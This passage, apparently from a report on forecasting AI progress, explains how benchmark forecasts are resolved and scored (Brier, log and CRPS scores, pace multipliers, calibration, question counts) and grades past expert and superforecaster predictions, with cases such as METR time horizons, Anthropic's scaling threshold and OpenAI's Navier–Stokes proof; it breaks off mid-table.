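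How scores are expressed can also affect whether a forecaster finds that the gaps between models are widening. Costa's record has scores for six models on both MMLU and its harder successor, MMLU-Pro. In percentages, the gaps between models are about 1.3 times as wide on MMLU-Pro. When the same scores are converted to log-odds, a scale that stretches differences near 0% and 100%, the gaps are about the same on both tests.

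The audit is a preprint by one author, who chose the systems by hand, partly because they were useful for linking compute to ability. The 73.2% figure describes his sample rather than all AI testing, and AI companies have much better data on their own models. He asks forecasters to state the exact test conditions and to choose the scoring method in advance, and this advice doesn't depend on the exact percentages.

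Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, raises the more basic question of whether equal multiples of the time horizon represent equal progress. METR's formula assumes that a task's difficulty for AI rises steadily with the logarithm of the time it takes people. Fithian recalculated the horizons of 26 AI systems on METR's 228 tasks without that assumption. He found that among tasks that take people about 2 to 30 minutes, longer ones are hardly more difficult for AI than shorter ones. Outside that range, the assumption holds up well.

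A modest improvement could therefore take a model from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one, while going from 30 minutes to five hours took a much larger one. Leading models crossed the easier range between March 2023, when GPT-4 had a horizon of about four minutes, and December 2024, when o1 had one of about 40 minutes, so trend lines that start in 2023 may exaggerate the underlying progress. This objection is weaker for lines that start in 2025, when the best models were already past 30 minutes.

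Even an accurate time horizon can be used to settle a question it doesn't measure. One of the measure's creators complains in a January note (METR, 2026) that people read it as the length of time an AI can work alone. The horizon measures task length by how long people take, and AI systems usually finish several times faster. A two-hour horizon also doesn't mean that an AI has a 50% chance of success on every two-hour task. GPT-5, whose horizon was a little over two hours, always succeeded on about a third of the tasks of roughly that length, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. METR's chart therefore can't settle a question about whether AI can "work independently for a day".

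### Milestones that companies judge themselves

Some milestones have no outside test. OpenAI had set itself the goal of building an "automated AI research intern" by September 2026, and on 6 September it announced that it had done so. It chose the measurements itself and defined the intern as a system that, under human direction, carries out well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

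OpenAI's own figures leave room for doubt. Help Net Security reported that more than half of the successful agent tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range had needed human intervention. The 35% success rate that OpenAI reported for October also applies to those tasks, which are much shorter than "a few days". Success rates ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that runs finished models. Whether this amounts to an intern depends on how much help "under human direction" allows. Human interns also need help, so the claim isn't absurd. But a forecaster can clearly score a 60% forecast that "OpenAI will announce an automated research intern by September 2026", and can't do the same for a 60% forecast that AI will do several days of research.

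When a company judges its own results, forecasts resolve very quickly, but the resolutions are less trustworthy. The direction of the bias depends on what the company gains. It has reason to announce early that it has reached a goal if that impresses investors, and to announce late that it has crossed a danger threshold if that would oblige it to do something expensive.

Anthropic has a threshold of the second sort. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out its safety commitments, describes a point of dramatic acceleration. According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), Anthropic must observe or expect overall progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and the automation of research must be a plausible cause. By then, the company plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring its own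 AI development closely.

Anthropic's August risk report said the company didn't believe it had reached this point. Rodriguez writes in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI* that the company then invited METR to check, and METR spent 11 weeks looking at internal data. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* quotes METR's estimate that benchmark scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause, and its best guess was that AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up.

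In the same week, Anthropic wrote in the filing for its stock-market launch that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the investigation, thinks the company has already crossed it. The threshold of 2 lies well inside METR's interval, so the measurement doesn't show which view is right. The words "or expect" support Cotra's view, since METR found that AI's contribution was still growing. One reason to doubt it is that benchmark scores cover only what is easy to measure, while the policy refers to overall progress.

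Outsiders can't do much to settle this. Much of the acceleration came from models that Anthropic hasn't released, and Anthropic says it redacted some evidence because the evidence could help competitors. METR had negotiated the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them, so readers know how much they are taking on trust. OpenAI didn't give readers that information when it announced its intern.

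### When only experts can check

OpenAI's claim to have solved the Navier–Stokes problem shows that a mathematical problem can be counted as solved on many different dates, even though a proof is either correct or not and so should be the easiest outcome to accept. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and the problem asks whether a smooth flow in three dimensions can break down, with speeds that grow without limit. The Clay Mathematics Institute made it one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems in 2000 and offered $1 million for a solution.

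OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a proof that smooth solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can break down. International Business Times' *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours* reports that about 10,000 AI agents produced the proof. Another model then spent 17 hours translating it into Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof.

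| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 September 2026 | OpenAI begins the effort |
| 6 September | The proof and its Lean version are complete |
| 8 September | OpenAI publishes both |
| 22 September | Mathematicians interviewed by the press believe the proof is correct |
| September 2028 or later | The Clay Institute can consider awarding the prize |

Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) appeared on the day of the announcement, when no one had independently verified the proof. Checking a proof in Lean makes a mistake in the reasoning very unlikely, but people still have to confirm that the statement Lean checked is the same as the institute's problem, because with one wrong definition, a correct proof could prove something else.

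Two weeks later, NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) reported that mathematicians believed the 166-page proof was technically correct but found it very hard to read. James Maynard of the University of Oxford said it was difficult to extract any human understanding from it. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University thought it could help the field after serious rewriting. Believing that a proof is correct is a weaker form of acceptance than having followed its argument, though it may be enough to resolve a forecasting question.

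The Clay Institute's rules for the prize require publication in a recognised outlet, a wait of at least two years after that, and general acceptance among mathematicians. A company's website almost certainly doesn't qualify as a recognised outlet, so publication there on 8 September probably didn't start the two-year wait. In the only previous case, Grigori Perelman posted his proof of the Poincaré conjecture online in 2002 and 2003, and the institute awarded him the prize in 2010.

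The choice of criteria could thus move the resolution of "Will AI solve a Millennium Prize Problem?" by years. A question tied to the prize might resolve No even if the proof is correct, since OpenAI says it doesn't intend to claim the money. If a question required AI to succeed without human help, people would argue about whether the proof qualified. OpenAI started work after hearing rumours that two researchers, Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, had solved a related problem, and mathematicians already expected Navier–Stokes to be the next of the seven problems to be solved.

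A question writer who wants a quick and dependable answer could require a Lean proof and name a few mathematicians to confirm that its statement matches the official problem. This is much less work than reading 166 pages, but it still needs willing experts, and relations between them and OpenAI are poor. On 11 September, twenty-five winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, signed a statement criticising the "misaligned goals" of AI companies and mathematicians. OpenAI responded ten days later by setting up an independent advisory group to help review and share new results. Martin Hairer, who signed the statement, is a member. The group has no say in how fast OpenAI produces new proofs, so the queue for human review could keep growing.

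## How forecasts are scored

Once someone has accepted an outcome, calculating a score takes seconds. Interpreting it takes more care, because some plausible scoring formulas reward forecasters for misstating their beliefs, and a few dozen AI questions are seldom enough to tell skill from luck.

### Yes-or-no questions

The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 for Yes and 0 for No. The logarithmic score, or log score, is −ln(P), where P is the probability the forecaster gave to what actually happened. Graders average either score over all the questions, and lower is better. (Metaculus leaves out the minus sign, so on its site higher is better.)

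| Invented forecast | Outcome | Brier score | Log score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Yes or No | 0.25 | 0.69 |
| 60% | Yes | 0.16 | 0.51 |
| 90% | Yes | 0.01 | 0.11 |
| 90% | No | 0.81 | 2.30 |
| 99% | No | 0.980 | 4.61 |
| 99.9% | No | 0.998 | 6.91 |

Statisticians call a scoring rule proper if forecasters can expect their best score by stating what they believe. Suppose a forecaster believes the chance of a Yes is p but states q:

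expected Brier score = p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

expected log score = −p ln q − (1 − p) ln(1 − q), which has slope (q − p) ÷ (q(1 − q))

The expected Brier score is lowest when the reported probability q equals the probability p that the forecaster believes, because the squared term is then zero. The expected log score is also lowest at p, because it falls as q rises to p and increases after that. Under both rules, forecasters therefore expect their best score when they report the probability they believe.

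*Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret* (Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds) shows in a footnote that the plain distance between forecast and outcome is not a proper score, meaning that forecasters can expect a better score by misreporting their beliefs. Someone who believes an event has a 60% chance expects a distance of 0.48 if they forecast 60%, but only 0.40 if they forecast 100%.

The two proper rules differ most on confident misses. If the answer is No, moving from 99% to 99.9% adds 0.018 to the Brier score and 2.3 to the log score. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* notes that the same move improves the log score by only 0.009 if the answer is Yes. One miss at 99.9% adds as much to the log score as ten answers of 50%, and a miss at 100% would make the score infinite, so Metaculus accepts only forecasts between 0.1% and 99.9%. It prefers the log score because it wants to forecast rare events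 with serious consequences. For those, the difference between 1% and 0.1% matters, but it barely changes the Brier score. However, one bad answer can outweigh a long good record under the log score.

### Numbers and dates

When the forecast is a spread of dates, a grader can turn it into many yes-or-no questions: had the event happened by the end of 2027, by the end of 2028, and so on? The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) adds up the squared errors on all of them:

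CRPS = ∫ (F(x) − H(x))² dx

Here F(x) is the forecaster's probability that the event has happened by date x, and H(x) is 0 before the event and 1 afterwards. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025) describes this score as the Brier score added up over every possible cut-off. Like the Brier score, it is proper.

Suppose forecasters A and B predict when an AI will reach some milestone, and it happens in 2029. A gave 20% to 2027, 30% to 2028, 30% to 2029 and 20% to 2030. B gave 70% to 2027 and 30% to 2029. Checking once a year gives a rough version of the score:

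| Had it happened by the end of | Answer | A's probability | B's probability | A's squared error | B's squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | No | 20% | 70% | 0.04 | 0.49 |
| 2028 | No | 50% | 70% | 0.25 | 0.49 |
| 2029 | Yes | 80% | 100% | 0.04 | 0 |
| 2030 | Yes | 100% | 100% | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | | | 0.33 | 0.98 |

The totals are in years. For a single date, the CRPS equals the size of the error, as *Beyond Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (2020) notes, so someone who had said only "2028" would score 1.

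A and B both gave the correct year a 30% probability, so both have a log score of 1.20. A's CRPS is much better because most of A's remaining probability was only a year from the outcome. *Predictive Inference Based on Markov Chain Monte Carlo Output* (2016) calls this property sensitivity to distance. This sensitivity suits AI timelines, where a forecast that misses by one year is far more useful than one that misses by ten.

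### Scoring before the event has happened

Now suppose a grader wants to score the same two forecasters in early 2029, before the milestone. The date is still unknown, but it must be later than 2028. A gave that a 50% chance and B gave it 30%, so their log scores are 0.69 and 1.20. For the CRPS, the grader adds up only the rows for 2027 and 2028, which gives 0.29 for A and 0.98 for B. In general, if nothing has happened by the grading date c:

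log score = −ln(1 − F(c))

CRPS = ∫ F(x)² dx, from the start of the forecast to c

*Proper Scoring Rules for Right-Censored Survival Data* (Jonkers, Van Wallendael and colleagues, 2026) derives both formulas by grouping all of the forecaster's probability after c into a single answer, "later than c", and then applying the ordinary score. The method comes from medicine, where a study may end while some patients are still alive. *When Are Scoring Rules Proper?* (2022) also proves that honest forecasts do best under this version of the log score.

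The earlier comparison of two forecasters after two uneventful years used the same calculation. Their probabilities of 71% and 93% give log scores of 0.34 and 0.07. The difference of 0.27 is the logarithm of the 1.3-to-1 ratio between the two probabilities.

Another way to handle a missing date is to estimate when the event will happen from the forecaster's own probabilities, then score the forecast against that estimate. In simulations where Jonkers and colleagues knew the true probabilities, methods that took weights from the forecast being tested sometimes ranked a worse forecast above the true one, while the researchers' own formulas ranked the true one first.

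But these formulas give the same score to two people who agree about the years up to 2028 and disagree about later years. They also work only if grading stops for reasons unrelated to when the event will happen, a condition that AI benchmarks can easily violate. If a test's makers retire it because systems are close to a perfect score, the record ends just before the event, and forecasters who expected it soon look worse than they should.

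### Comparing a forecast with a baseline

A Brier score of 0.15 is excellent if the questions were close to coin tosses, but poor if they were easy. Even a forecaster who knew each event's true probability p would have an expected score of p(1 − p), and nobody knows how large that is for real questions. Graders therefore compare a forecast with another forecast of the same events.

The simplest comparison is with a forecast of no change. Test X stood at 55% when forecasting began. Suppose someone predicts 75% for the end of 2027, a trend line gives 78%, and the result is 81%. The forecaster's error is 6 points, no change misses by 26 and the trend line misses by 3. A common summary is the skill score:

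skill = 1 − (forecaster's error ÷ baseline's error)

The forecaster's skill is 77% against a forecast of no change and −100% against the trend line. AI scores rise so regularly that almost anyone can beat a forecast of no change. The trend line is therefore usually the better test of whether a forecaster's judgment added anything.

*Local scale invariance and robustness of proper scoring rules* (2019) warns that skill scores are in general improper, even when the underlying score is proper. Suppose the baseline forecast is 90% and a forecaster believes 50%. The baseline's Brier score is 0.01 after a Yes and 0.81 after a No. If the forecaster's score is divided by the baseline's, an error after a Yes counts 81 times as much as an equal error after a No, and the forecaster does best by saying 99%. Subtracting the baseline's score instead avoids this, because the forecaster can't change the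 amount subtracted.

Metaculus's Baseline score compares a forecast with one that gives every outcome the same probability. For yes-or-no questions, the score is 100 × (1 + log₂ P), where P is the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome. A forecast of 80% scores +68 if the answer is Yes and −132 if it is No.

The site averages this score over the whole time the question was due to stay open. If a 100-day question resolves Yes after 20 days, the remaining 80 days count as zero, and a forecaster who said 80% throughout gets only +14. Without the zeros, forecasters could raise their scores by predicting almost 100% at the start, when the question can end only by resolving Yes, and lowering their forecasts later.

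Metaculus also calculates a Peer score, which is 100 times the average difference between a forecaster's log score and everyone else's. Suppose three people give 80%, 60% and 30%, and the event happens. Their Peer scores are about +63, +20 and −84, which add up to zero apart from rounding. The Peer score makes hard and easy questions comparable, since everyone faced the same ones, but it can't reveal a mistake that all the forecasters share. If everyone expects AI to progress too slowly, the person who is least wrong still gets a high Peer score.

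The Brier Index, which Kučinskas and colleagues at the Forecasting Research Institute introduced in March 2026, keeps the Brier score but changes its scale:

Brier Index = (1 − √Brier score) × 100%

Always answering 50% gives an index of 50%, and perfect foresight gives 100%. On ForecastBench, the institute's test of AI forecasters, superforecasters' Brier score of 0.086 converts to an index of 70.6%, and the best AI systems' score of 0.103 converts to 67.9%. Converting the scores keeps the ranking the same but changes the trends, because a straight line on one scale is curved on the other. Extending the AI systems' trend gave a projected date for matching superforecasters of March 2027 with the Brier score and May 2027 with the index.

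The institute describes the index as proper, meaning that forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they believe, but a reader disputed this in the comments. The reader is right about a single question, where the square root of the Brier score is the absolute difference between the forecast and the outcome, a measure that rewards forecasters for overstating their certainty. Over hundreds of questions, the average Brier score varies little, so a forecaster gains almost nothing by exaggerating.

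### The pace multiplier

Scenarios such as *AI 2027* come without probabilities, so their graders use the pace multiplier. For a milestone that has arrived, this is the forecast time divided by the actual time, as described earlier. For a quantity that people can measure along the way:

pace multiplier = progress made ÷ progress forecast

Suppose a scenario covers one year and makes six measurable predictions:

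| Measure | Start | Forecast after one year | Actual | Pace multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark score | 40% | 80% | 60% | 0.5 |
| Time horizon (in doublings) | 1 hour | 8 hours | 4.3 hours | 0.7 |
| Speed-up of AI research | 1.5x | 2.0x | 1.6x | 0.2 |
| AI chips in use | 1 million | 3 million | 3 million | 1.0 |
| Power for data centres | 1 GW | 2 GW | 2 GW | 1.0 |
| Largest data centre | 100 MW | 300 MW | 280 MW | 0.9 |

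The mean of the six multipliers is 0.72 and the median is 0.80. But three of the six are about computing power. If a grader first averages those three into one category, the mean of the four categories is 0.59 and the median is 0.60. Depending only on how the grader averages, a milestone that the scenario puts 24 months after its start would arrive after 30 months, at a pace of 0.80, or after 41 months, at a pace of 0.59.

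The averaging method changed the result in AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026). The multiplier was between 58% and 66% when the graders averaged by category. When they averaged the individual predictions, the mean was 75% and the median 84%, because seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power. The graders prefer the lower figures because they are mainly uncertain about what AI can do with a given amount of computing power. That is a good reason, but a grader who sees both results before choosing can always find a reason to prefer one of them. The safest practice is to publish the categories and the averaging method with the scenario.

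The choice of metrics also affects scores. For its next grading, in August 2026, the AI Futures Project dropped the benchmark predictions for mid-2025 and the computing predictions for late 2025. The new range of 70% to 90% therefore can't be compared directly with the old one, and some of the apparent catch-up may come from the change of metrics.

The score also depends on whether progress is measured in doublings or in hours. In the invented table, the time horizon completed 2.1 of the three forecast doublings, which gives a score of 0.7. Measured in hours, it gained 3.3 of the forecast 7, which gives 0.47. Doublings are the better unit for anything that grows exponentially.

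A mistake about the starting point can distort a score the most. Suppose the graders later learn that AI sped up research by only 1.1x at the start, not 1.5x. The speed-up has then grown by 0.5x, as much as the scenario forecast, and the multiplier rises from 0.2 to 1.0. The scenario predicted the right rate of growth from the wrong starting level. The AI 2027 authors gave this explanation for their lowest multiplier, 17% for the speed-up of AI research, in comments on an article at Second Thoughts, a blog about AI. Averaging can also hide a disagreement between metrics. The same article quoted 80% for company revenue, but that number was the average of revenue, which was ahead of the scenario, and company valuation, which was at 44% of the forecast pace.

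A multiplier of 1 therefore doesn't prove that a scenario was accurate, because one metric at 0.5 and another at 1.5 average to 1.

### Calibration

A forecaster is calibrated if events happen as often as the stated probabilities imply. For example, about 70% of the events given a 70% chance should occur. To measure the true frequency at the 70% level to within 5 percentage points, with 95% confidence, a grader needs about 320 independent questions at that level alone.

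Calibrated forecasts aren't necessarily useful, and Paleka and colleagues warn that rewarding calibration can penalise good forecasters. Suppose 30 of 100 events happen. One forecaster says 30% every time and is perfectly calibrated, with a Brier score of 0.21. Another says 80% for 40 of the events, of which 28 happen, and 10% for the other 60, of which two happen. The second forecaster's probabilities are too high in both groups, but their Brier score is 0.11, which is lower and therefore better, because they distinguish likely events from unlikely ones.

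### How many questions it takes

To find out which of two forecasters is better, a grader can compare their Brier scores on the same questions. The better forecaster's expected lead per question is the difference between the two mean squared errors in probability, because p(1 − p) is the same for both. Luck varies much more than that. If each forecaster's errors are independent, the number of questions a grader needs is:

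n = 7.84 × 4v(a² + b²) ÷ (b² − a²)²

The better forecaster's typical error is a, the worse forecaster's is b, and v is the average of p(1 − p). The factor 7.84 gives the grader an 80% chance of detecting a difference at the usual 5% significance level. In *A Prediction Tournament Paradox*, Aldous (2021) simulated tournaments with true probabilities spread evenly from 5% to 95%, so v is 0.1675.

| Better forecaster's typical error | Worse forecaster's typical error | Questions needed | Chance that the better one leads after 100 questions (Aldous) |
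|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 30 points | 82 | 99% |
| 10 points | 20 points | 292 | 92% |
| 10 points | 15 points | 1,093 | 78% |

Metaculus Journal's *Comparing Two Forecasters in an Ideal World* reached a similar conclusion with the log score. A forecaster whose probabilities were off by 6.5 percentage points on average beat a perfect forecaster in about 24% of simulated 50-question tournaments.

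A large general tournament can only just separate forecasters whose typical errors differ by ten points. According to *FutureEval Spring Results*, a contest between AI forecasters and human professionals had 297 scored questions in early 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament has only 38 questions with known outcomes. With 38 independent questions, a forecaster with a typical error of 10 points would lead one with a typical error of 20 points about 84% of the time, but the lead would be statistically significant only about 17% of the time.

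Winning a big tournament is even weaker evidence of accuracy. When Aldous simulated 300 contestants with typical errors from 0 to 30 percentage points, the winner was most likely to be around the 100th most accurate, and the very best forecasters never won. The best forecasters all gave nearly the same probabilities and got nearly the same score. Less accurate contestants made varied errors, and some scored better because their errors happened to move their forecasts toward what occurred. The effect was weaker when even the best contestants made sizeable errors. The simulation also leaves out, as Aldous acknowledges, that real forecasters read the same evidence and tend to make the same mistakes.

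### Why fifty AI questions can count as five

These calculations all assume that the questions are independent, which AI questions are far from being. A better training method can raise coding and mathematics scores in the same year and also increase revenue. If one forecaster expects faster progress than another on every question, that one development largely determines which of them scores better.

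Statisticians express the loss as an effective number of questions:

effective number = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Here ρ is the average correlation between the forecasters' score differences on any two questions. With 50 questions and a correlation of 0.2, the effective number of questions is 4.6. Adding more questions of the same kind hardly helps, since even a thousand would count as slightly less than five. A correlation of only 0.02 would reduce 297 questions to an effective 43. Nobody has measured ρ well for AI forecasts, but adding questions about different years and subjects should lower it more than adding benchmarks would.

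When questions are correlated, forecasters can also reach the top of a leaderboard by gambling. Paleka and colleagues describe a forecaster in 2023 who thinks the next US presidential election is a toss-up but answers every question about 2025 as if one side had won. Suppose 20 AI questions will all resolve Yes if progress speeds up and No if it doesn't, and the two outcomes are equally likely. An honest forecaster says 50% on every question and gets a Brier score of 0.25 either way. A gambler who says 90% on every question gets either 0.01 or 0.81. The gambler's average of 0.41 is worse, but the gambler still beats the honest forecaster half the time. So after a year of fast progress, some of the people at the top of an AI leaderboard will be there because of one bold guess. Metaculus reduces the problem by giving closely related tournament questions less weight.

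### One big miss or a lasting bias

Astral Codex Ten reports that leading human and AI forecasters have underestimated the speed of AI progress every year. For example, in the summer of 2026 they gave a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem that year. If OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof counts, that forecast has a Brier score of 0.90 and a log score of 3.0.

Some of the experts the blog consulted think forecasters shouldn't change their methods. A 5% event should happen one time in 20, and since AI abilities rise together, many misses between 2022 and 2026 may count as only one. On this view, later errors are as likely to be in the other direction. Other experts think AI is unusual. Good forecasters normally start from how often similar things happened in the past and adjust slightly, but in AI this may work less well than reasoning from one big idea, such as the steady returns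 from scaling. If so, the bias will last until forecasters change their methods.

Which view is right depends partly on when people made the forecasts. If someone made 30 forecasts in 2022 and all of them proved too low by 2025, the misses could well reflect a single mistake that the forecaster had no chance to correct. A calibrated forecaster who instead makes a new forecast each year learns from the last surprise, so the next one should be equally likely to go either way. The chance of progress being faster than forecast five years in a row would then be 1 in 32, or about 3%.

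If the forecasts had erred in the same direction every year, that would be fairly strong evidence of a lasting bias. But people collect examples of failed forecasts more eagerly than accurate ones, and the 2025 survey's median forecast for SWE-bench Verified was a clear exception because it was too high. A fair test would score every question from each yearly round against a trend line and count the round as one result. The monthly LEAP surveys could provide results faster, but only from forecasts whose periods don't overlap, since otherwise a single surprise would count several times.

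## What became of forecasts by experts and skilled forecasters

Graders need forecasts made in several different years to tell a lasting bias from a single large error. The oldest large set comes from the 352 researchers who answered AI Impacts' first survey in 2016, and the newest comes from panels whose questions about 2026 are almost settled.

### Ten years of surveys

Besides asking about human-level AI, the 2016 survey asked when AI would be able to do 32 narrower tasks, such as folding laundry, writing simple Python code and winning at the video game *StarCraft*. Levermore (2023) compared the median answers with events up to February 2023, six and a half years after the survey. A task counted as feasible if a leading laboratory could do it within a year, so he tested the forecasts for the first five and a half years and allowed one more year for a public demonstration. He judged that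 AI had done 10 of the 32 tasks, compared with about nine implied by the researchers' probabilities.

Their average Brier score was 0.21. Levermore recalculated it as if they had expected everything sooner or later than they did:

| Change to every forecast date | Brier score |
|---|---|
| 1.5 times sooner | 0.29 |
| 1.2 times sooner | 0.24 |
| None | 0.21 |
| 1.2 times later | 0.25 |
| 1.5 times later | 0.26 |

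The researchers had the overall pace about right, since every shift makes the score worse. But a score of 0.21 isn't hard to reach when only a third of the events happen. Someone who gave every milestone the same 28% chance (nine in 32) would have scored 0.22.

Levermore also assigned the forecasts to the milestones at random and got 0.31, which suggests that the researchers knew something about which tasks would come first. But that was a single random draw, and the average over all possible draws is about 0.27. AI had advanced faster than the researchers expected in writing and coding, and more slowly in games and robotics.

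His method was somewhat unfair to them. He had only three points for each milestone and rounded down, so a task with a 10% chance at three years and a 50% chance at ten counted as 10%. He estimates that his simplifications made the score 5 to 10% worse.

Scott Alexander graded the same list later in 2023, in *Through a Glass Darkly*, and was amazed at how well the researchers had done. Their median date for AI writing a good high-school history essay was 2023, which he judged exactly right, though in February Levermore had marked it as not yet achieved. The only result he found outside their 90% ranges was for *Angry Birds*, a simple video game. They had been 90% sure that AI would beat the best human players by then, and it hadn't.

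For the next survey, in the summer of 2022, AI Impacts put the same questions to 740 researchers, most of them new. An AI called Pluribus had beaten a World Series of Poker champion in 2019, but the median respondent expected AI to be good enough to win the World Series of Poker in 2027. Respondents may have assumed that a question about something already achieved must mean something harder. That would not explain their forecasts for five milestones that, according to the judges, ChatGPT met only about three months after the survey ended. The median forecasts for those five ranged from four to ten years.

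When Alexander graded the forecasts, nine milestones had arrived earlier than the 2022 respondents expected. None could have counted as late yet, because none of the median dates had passed. The respondents had given eight of the nine less than a 10% chance of happening so early. With 32 milestones, about three such surprises would have been normal.

Alexander suspects that many respondents pick a number of years that sounds right for a hard problem, regardless of the current year. Between 2016 and 2022, the typical milestone's date moved three years later. Some of that movement could reflect the passage of time, as with Metaculus's date for weakly general AI, but that can't explain why respondents gave future dates for things that had already happened. If Alexander is right, the good score from 2016 was partly luck, because the habit of answering "five to ten years" fit that period but not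 the next one.

The later surveys changed the main forecast much more. Portfolio gives these dates for a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence:

| Survey | Date | Years away |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 45 |
| 2022 | 2059 | 37 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 24 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 18 |

After hardly changing for six years, the forecast date moved by 12 years in little more than one. AI Impacts kept almost all the questions the same, according to its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), so new wording doesn't explain the jump. The team did broaden the sample, inviting researchers from six conferences and journals in 2023, up from two in 2022. But the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4 between the two surveys seems a more likely cause.

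Later respondents considered the earlier dates too late, but they could also be wrong, so their answers don't settle the forecast. AI Impacts collected the newest answers in December 2024 and did not publish them until September 2026. Even on METR's slowest trend, time horizons doubled three times in those 21 months.

Fifteen of the 32 milestones from 2016 had a median date of mid-2026, and six of those had happened by Levermore's grading, so a new grading could settle the other nine. Some of the most distant dates may turn out to be the least accurate. In 2016 the median date for AI proving theorems worthy of top mathematics journals was 2066, and in 2022 it was 2037. If such a journal accepts OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof, the older date will have been about 40 years too late. *Hurtling through 2026* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026) revisits its author's January 2026 prediction that AI wouldn't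 get a paper into a top mathematics journal that year. By the summer the author had decided that the prediction had failed, but on a closer look found the case more ambiguous.

### Benchmark forecasts from 2021 to 2023

The surveys asked about tasks that somebody later had to judge, while Jacob Steinhardt, a professor at Berkeley, asked questions with numerical answers. In August 2021 he paid people on the forecasting platform Hypermind to predict what the best scores on four benchmarks would be on 30 June of each of the next four years. One benchmark was MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems on which the best AI then scored about 7%.

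The forecasters' prediction of 12.7% on MATH proved far too low. Ten months later the result was 50.3%, achieved by a new model called Minerva. One participant recalled that Hypermind's website limited how wide a range people could enter, which would have made some forecasts look more confident than the forecasters were.

Steinhardt thought other experts, himself included, would have done no better, so in July 2022 he published his own forecasts for the following June. Steinhardt (2023) reports in *AI forecasting two years in* that they held up well. The MATH result, 69.6%, fell at the 41st percentile of his forecast, which means he had given a 41% chance to a lower score. The result on the knowledge test MMLU fell at the 66th percentile. The Metaculus community's forecasts were slightly better than his.

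Hypermind's forecasters predicted MATH performance well in that round, but their MMLU forecast was far too low. Their median forecast for MMLU in July 2022 was 72.5%, although Steinhardt had calculated that combining the methods of two existing models would already give 74.2%. GPT-4 later scored 86.4%.

He also checked whether he had been right for the right reasons. He had expected gains on MMLU to come mainly from larger models, and they did. On MATH he had forgotten that developers usually train larger models on more data, which raises scores further. Two questions are too few to show whether a forecaster is skilled, but graders can check more when a forecaster publishes an argument than when he publishes only a number.

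Soon after the June 2023 date, GPT-4 reached 84.3% on MATH by writing and running code, but this didn't count because the question banned calculators, as do the competitions from which the problems come. The last forecasts in the series were for Metaculus' *What will be state-of-the-art performance on the MATH dataset* (2022), which closed in June 2025. It was due to be resolved on 29 August, but in October an administrator had still not resolved it.

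### Forecasts made in 2022 for the next three years

The superforecasters and experts in XPT finished their forecasts in October 2022, a month before ChatGPT came out. By mid-2025, 38 of their questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* lists the average probability that each group had given to what AI actually achieved:

| Measure | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
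|---|---|---|
| MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

AI systems reached gold-medal level at the Olympiad in July 2025, and the institute published its analysis that September. If the percentages are the chances forecasters gave to a result at least this good, a calibrated forecaster's would average about 50%. Both groups therefore underestimated progress, superforecasters especially. But all four results stem from the rapid improvement of language models, so together they are little more evidence of poor forecasting than a single miss would be.

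AI experts may have done better than superforecasters partly because they followed AI news more closely. In the tournament's first stage, superforecasters were 95% sure that the best MATH score in 2024 would be below 55%. Minerva reached 50% at about the time they were answering. Steinhardt points out that the experts may have done better simply because they had heard about Minerva's result.

Both groups made the opposite mistake about climate technology, expecting more progress than occurred, so they weren't generally pessimistic about new technology. The median superforecaster expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, and the median expert expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. The median forecasts for carbon dioxide captured from the air by machines that year were 0.32 million tonnes among superforecasters and 0.60 million among experts, but the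 actual amount was 0.01 million.

Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. The gap between the best and worst participant groups was 0.18 standard deviations, which wasn't statistically significant. A comparison group of educated members of the public did far worse. Its average score would have been at about the 3rd percentile of the tournament.

Yet individual participants failed to beat two formulas, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. The institute attributes this to the many questions about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. A forecast of no change would have done very badly on the AI benchmarks, so this result reflects the other questions more than the AI benchmarks. The median of the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than the typical individual.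 There is weak evidence that the median beat the no-change formula and no evidence that it beat the trend formula.

### One year ahead in 2025

AI Digest's survey of 421 people asked about a much shorter period, from the winter of 2024–25 to the end of 2025. Graders published the results within four weeks of the deadline. Participants could add an 80% interval, a range that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer. These are Epoch AI's figures:

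| Question | Starting value | Median forecast | Outcome | 80% intervals that contained the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
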